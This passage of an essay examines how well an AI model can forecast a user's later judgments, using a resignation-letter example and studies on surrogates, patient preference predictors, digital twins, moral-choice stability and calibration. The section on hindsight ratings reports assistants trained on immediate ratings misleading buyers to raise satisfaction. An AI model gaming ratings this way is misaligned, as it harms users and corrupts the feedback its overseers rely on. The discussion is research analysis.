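Present endorsement therefore isn't enough for factual beliefs, because the process also has to track the truth. The case of the closed community suggests that endorsement isn't always necessary either. The rule is most useful for changes in values, if we add that the person must know what the assistant is doing and why. One test is whether the process would still work after full disclosure. A good argument still works when the person making it explains her aim, and therapists routinely explain their methods to patients, but flattery usually loses its effect when the flatterer admits to it.

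Some experimental evidence supports disclosure. Costello and colleagues had a model argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. It's unclear how much of this drop was due to the disclosure, because the second conversation also involved an AI arguing for a conclusion. The participants had also held their new beliefs for only a few minutes, and someone who has based two years of decisions on what an assistant told her may find that belief much harder to give up.

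After two years, the assistant may also have shaped her view of which processes are acceptable. If it has always praised her for consulting it, she will probably say that consulting it is a fine way to make decisions. A statement she wrote before she began relying on the assistant may help, though it can become outdated. People whose opinions the assistant hasn't shaped are another check, so on a large decision it should encourage her to talk to her sister or a friend before it treats her agreement as settled.

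The assistant can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet, because if it says nothing about the bonus, Maya will wake up with a false belief that it could have corrected. But it can choose an order that keeps her answers informative. At 11:30 it can show her the clause, so that she doesn't have to take its word for what the contract says. It can then ask what she wants to do before mentioning its forecast that she will regret the letter. If the letter is still in her drafts in the morning, "Do you want me to send this?" is a better question than "Aren't you glad we waited?"

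## How well later judgments can be predicted

Maya's assistant relies on a forecast when she can't answer, or when it has to decide whether a question is worth her time. In the story, the assistant simply has a credence of 0.7 that she will regret the letter. A real assistant would need a record of past forecasts to justify that number, and whether it can build that record depends on what it is forecasting.

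The assistant can easily check a forecast of what Maya will say in the morning. It is harder to check a forecast of what she will say after a weekend of careful thought, because somebody has to get her to do the thinking, but the assistant can record its forecast on Friday and compare it with her answer on Sunday. The political scientist James Fishkin has collected such answers since the 1990s in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after a weekend of briefings and discussion.

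Nobody can directly check a forecast of what a person would conclude under ideal conditions, with full information and no mistakes, because nobody ever meets those conditions. If the assistant forecasts that she would stay, and after the weekend she decides to leave, a defender of the forecast can always say that she needed another week. It would be indirect evidence for the forecasts if they matched people's answers better after a weekend of thought than after an hour, and better still after a month.

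Another limit is that the assistant can check its forecast only for the action it takes. If it sends the letter, it can find out whether Maya regrets sending it, but not whether she would have regretted keeping it. To check both forecasts, researchers need many similar people, some of whom sent their letters and some of whom didn't.

### People's forecasts of their own change

Like other people, Maya may be poor at predicting her own views over long periods. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them women who visited the website of a French television show about happiness. Some participants predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with the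 reports of 40-year-olds. At every age they could analyze, people expected less change in their personalities, values and tastes than people ten years older remembered.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some participants would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years by their current favorite band. Others would pay only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band they had loved ten years earlier.

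Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have some data on actual personality change, from a separate American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On their measure of similarity, where a higher number means less change, the survey result was 0.52. In their own sample, the figure for remembered change was almost the same, 0.51, but people predicted less change, with a figure of 0.65. The researchers had no such check for values, which matter more to an assistant.

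The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which Berreby reports. Suppose Maya thinks each of five things, such as her favorite food and her best friend, has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess about each is "the same", so she will predict no changes, even though she expects 1.5 changes on average and, if the five are independent, is 83% sure of at least one. The same problem affects personality scores. If she thinks her score is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best single guess is that it won't change.

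Two of the results partly answer this. The researchers asked 1,163 people directly how much they would "change as a person" and still found the gap, though only by comparison with remembered change. Participants had also originally answered questions about such things as favorite foods and friends, which they should remember reliably, on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". That scale lets people express doubt, and the effect measured with it was about a third as large as in the main analysis (0.06 against 0.19), though still significant. So the illusion is probably real but smaller than the headline result suggests.

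If Maya says that two years at the new firm wouldn't change her much, her assistant can reasonably tell her that people tend to underestimate how much they will change. It can't predict from these data which way she will change. Because the data cover decades, they are also little help in predicting how she will feel the next morning.

### Relatives and patient preference predictors

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, most American states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict those choices. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after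 a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates scored above 68%.)

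Couples seem to overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analyzed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, but 27.3% guessed wrong about resuscitation and others didn't know. Still, on three questions, people who said they knew their partner's wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more than people who said they didn't know them.

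On another question, 94.6% of respondents said they would refuse life-prolonging measures if recovery of mental capacity was unlikely. Only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer, so a stranger who guessed "refuse" every time would have done better.

The same caution applies to AI. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning, trained on 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey. Its developers built one version from demographic data, one from data typically found in medical records, and one from richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. But always guessing "yes" would have been right for the 63.3% of people in Meier and colleagues' study who wanted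 resuscitation. The two samples differ, but the comparison suggests that using data about the individual added perhaps seven percentage points of accuracy.

All of these tests use healthy or at least competent people who imagine being ill. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to build a predictor from a language model trained on a patient's own writing and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they explain that nobody can fully check a forecast in a real case, because the patient can't answer at the time and may die or never recover. If she does recover, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her. They propose testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity, using only earlier data, and comparing the forecasts with what those people say shortly before they lose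 it and, where possible, after they recover.

A system could perfectly predict what a healthy woman says about a future coma and still fail to predict what she will want when she is ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws this distinction and cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to foresee. Similarly, an assistant that learned from Maya's calm remarks about resigning would predict what she thinks of a hypothetical night when she is calm, but she may think differently the morning after a real one.

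### People who differ from the majority

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that when Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, they claimed accuracy for an "average person". Such a predictor can still be very inaccurate for everyone else. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 patients and their surrogates, who considered treatments for a stroke. Across four choices, the surrogates guessed the patients' preferences correctly 76.5% of the time. The table gives the results for three of these choices, and its last column shows how often a person would be right by always guessing the more popular answer.

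| Choice | Patients with the less popular preference | How many of them the surrogates guessed correctly | Surrogates' overall accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 5 refused the drug | 1 | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 19 wanted the procedure | 2 | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 43 wanted the trial | 9 | 74% | 78.5% |

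A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first row, patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so pairs matched at random would have agreed in about 95.1% of cases. The actual pairs agreed in 96%, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For one choice, kappa was slightly below zero.

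Suppose an assistant has learned from thousands of users that nine in ten people who resign by letter at midnight later regret it. If it holds back every such letter, it will be right about 90% of the people and wrong about the other 10%, who meant what they wrote. Those people most need the assistant to know them individually, but an overall accuracy figure won't show that it misjudges all of them. Developers should therefore report separately how often the system recognizes someone who differs from the majority.

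### Simulating a particular person

Language models can use much more information about a person than her age and education. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), an AI interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to survey questions. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, which shows how often people repeat their own answers.

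*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% accuracy often reported for these simulations is normalized, meaning the simulation's accuracy is divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her simulation matches 68% of her answers, the normalized accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. Simulations given only demographic information scored about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 percentage points.

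However, a forecaster can sometimes predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. If a woman answers "yes" to a question four times out of five, at random, two of her answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A forecaster who always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 80/68 = 118%. A simulation with a normalized score of 85% may therefore be more than 15 points below the best possible forecast.

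How accurate predictions appear also depends on the measure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested how well simulations of people, called digital twins, distinguished one participant from another. Detailed personal information improved the results, but the correlation between twins and humans was still only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. According to the paper, another study reported much higher correlations because it calculated them across questions for each participant. A twin can score well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as liking holidays more than dental work. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which uses data from 2,058 Americans who repeated 17 tasks, treats the two measures separately.

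More information about a person helps only if the prediction method can use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then had the models predict further decisions. The examples made little or no difference to accuracy. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. Language models newer than the mid-2025 ones tested may learn better from examples. Still, having read two years of Maya's email doesn't guarantee that an assistant can predict her judgments.

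### Moral choices that change within days

The most detailed study of how unstable judgments affect the models that learn from them is also about kidney allocation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

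On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time for no predictable reason, no model can predict her answers with more than 80% accuracy. Answers were less stable when the choice was hard for that person, when she weighed many features, and, to a lesser extent, when she took longer to decide, so carelessness wasn't the only cause of the variation.

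The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. The researchers then split participants at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
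| More stable | More stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | The same, though they began by weighing more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Little, as they went on weighing many features |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | They kept weighing many features but changed how much each one counted |

The researchers then trained neural networks to predict each person's choices. For one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everybody's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the number of comparisons since the network's training increased,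 even though the whole study lasted little more than a week.

The researchers think an AI should follow a legitimate change in someone's judgment, such as one that comes from further reflection, and ignore one that comes from fatigue or wandering attention. They couldn't tell the two apart from their data. People who came to rely on a single feature may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. People whose answers kept varying may not have formed a view yet, or may have been judging each case afresh because a life was at stake. The right technical remedy also depends on the cause, since giving more weight to recent choices is right if a person has changed her mind but wrong if she was only getting tired.

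Someone who picks patient A twice and then B three times has probably changed her mind, whereas someone who alternates between them probably has no settled view. But growing fatigue could also cause the switch from A to B, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons, which would help, though people don't always know them. On one of the study's three measures, participants with the most stable answers were the least accurate about how they decided, apparently because they said they weighed features that had little effect on their choices.

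### Ratings given in hindsight

Developers can train an assistant to take later judgments into account without forecasting any particular person's. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that people rate highly right after reading them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating depends on what the person expects to happen next, so the assistant can raise it by making her too optimistic. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rating comes after a model has simulated what the person would do and how it would turn out.

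The simulation can be imperfect and still remove the incentive to mislead. If an assistant tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, the lie raises her expectations but doesn't change the television that arrives in the simulation. This works only if the model that simulates the outcome doesn't treat the assistant's claims as facts.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a larger Llama model simulating both the customer and the world. When they trained an adviser on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual results got worse. Training with simulated outcomes improved both. The researchers then tested two shopping advisers on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. After choosing, participants rated the adviser, learned whether their purchase met the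 requirement, and rated the adviser again. Buyers could then return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
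| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers received nearly the same immediate ratings, although most of one adviser's buyers wanted to return what they bought. This is good evidence that a rating given after the consequences are known is better than one given before. But the researchers had told participants what to want, so hindsight could only correct factual mistakes. The study couldn't show what happens when someone gets exactly what she asked for and finds that she no longer cares about it.

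People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so an adviser that talked someone out of buying an excellent television would get no complaint in hindsight. Similarly, Maya might never hear about the career she missed because her assistant held the letter. Simulations are also limited to the consequences that the model predicts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when effects unfold in stages over a long time, as they do after a resignation.

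Regret over buying a television is easy to measure by counting returns, but direct tests on larger decisions are scarce. Work from 2026 has mostly measured other things. HorizonBench uses simulated users, and studies of digital twins compare answers to surveys and short tasks. The proposed tests of personalized patient predictors have not yet been done. None of this establishes how well an AI can predict what a real person will think of a major decision after a weekend of careful thought.

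### Calibration

An assistant that acts on forecasts needs to know how far to trust them. Forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but they should also separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose Maya wants to send an angry message on 100 nights, and she regrets 30 of the messages. One assistant puts the chance of regret at 30% every night. Another puts it at 90% on 20 nights, when she regrets 18 messages, and at 15% on the other 80, when she regrets 12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell her which messages to worry about. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first assistant and 0.12 for the second.

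Angry messages may be common enough to build up such a record, but resignations aren't. Even if the assistant had seen ten nights like this one and Maya had regretted seven of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. To narrow that range, the assistant has to use evidence about other people, which risks treating her as typical when she isn't. Telling her "you've regretted this before, though I've only seen it twice" would be more honest than giving her a figure of 70%.

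### When the person hears the forecast

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose half the people in Maya's position would regret sending the letter if they heard no forecast. If an assistant tells them they will probably regret it, 80% do, because they start looking for signs of a mistake. If it tells them they will probably be glad, only 20% regret it. Either forecast will be right 80% of the time, even though the assistant has no idea who would have regretted the letter without hearing one.

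Checking calibration won't reveal whether a forecast has influenced the judgment it predicts. Suppose 80% of a group would later approve of a choice if they were given a forecast above 50%, but only 20% would if the forecast were below 50%. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would then both be perfectly calibrated. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, as long as their reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. But there may be several correct forecasts, and an assistant that picks one of them partly decides how people will feel. A forecast can also push someone away from what it predicts, for example if Maya sends the letter because she resents a machine telling her that she won't mean it in the morning.

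A prediction can't influence patients who are already unconscious, but it could influence them earlier. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a preference predictor could fill in a person's advance directive for her to check and edit while she is still well. This might help people who would never start with a blank form. It would also make the predictor look more accurate than it is, because some people will approve whatever is already there. To measure this effect, researchers could give half the participants the completed form and the rest a blank one. If the predictor matched 70% of the answers on blank forms and 90% on completed ones, the extra 20 points would come from showing people the prediction.

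Maya's assistant could test its forecasts in a similar way. It could give her the facts every time, such as the clause about the bonus. It could also record its forecast of regret but not show it to her until she has answered in the morning. She would have to agree to this in advance. If she asks for the forecast at 11:30, the assistant should tell her and leave that night out of its score.
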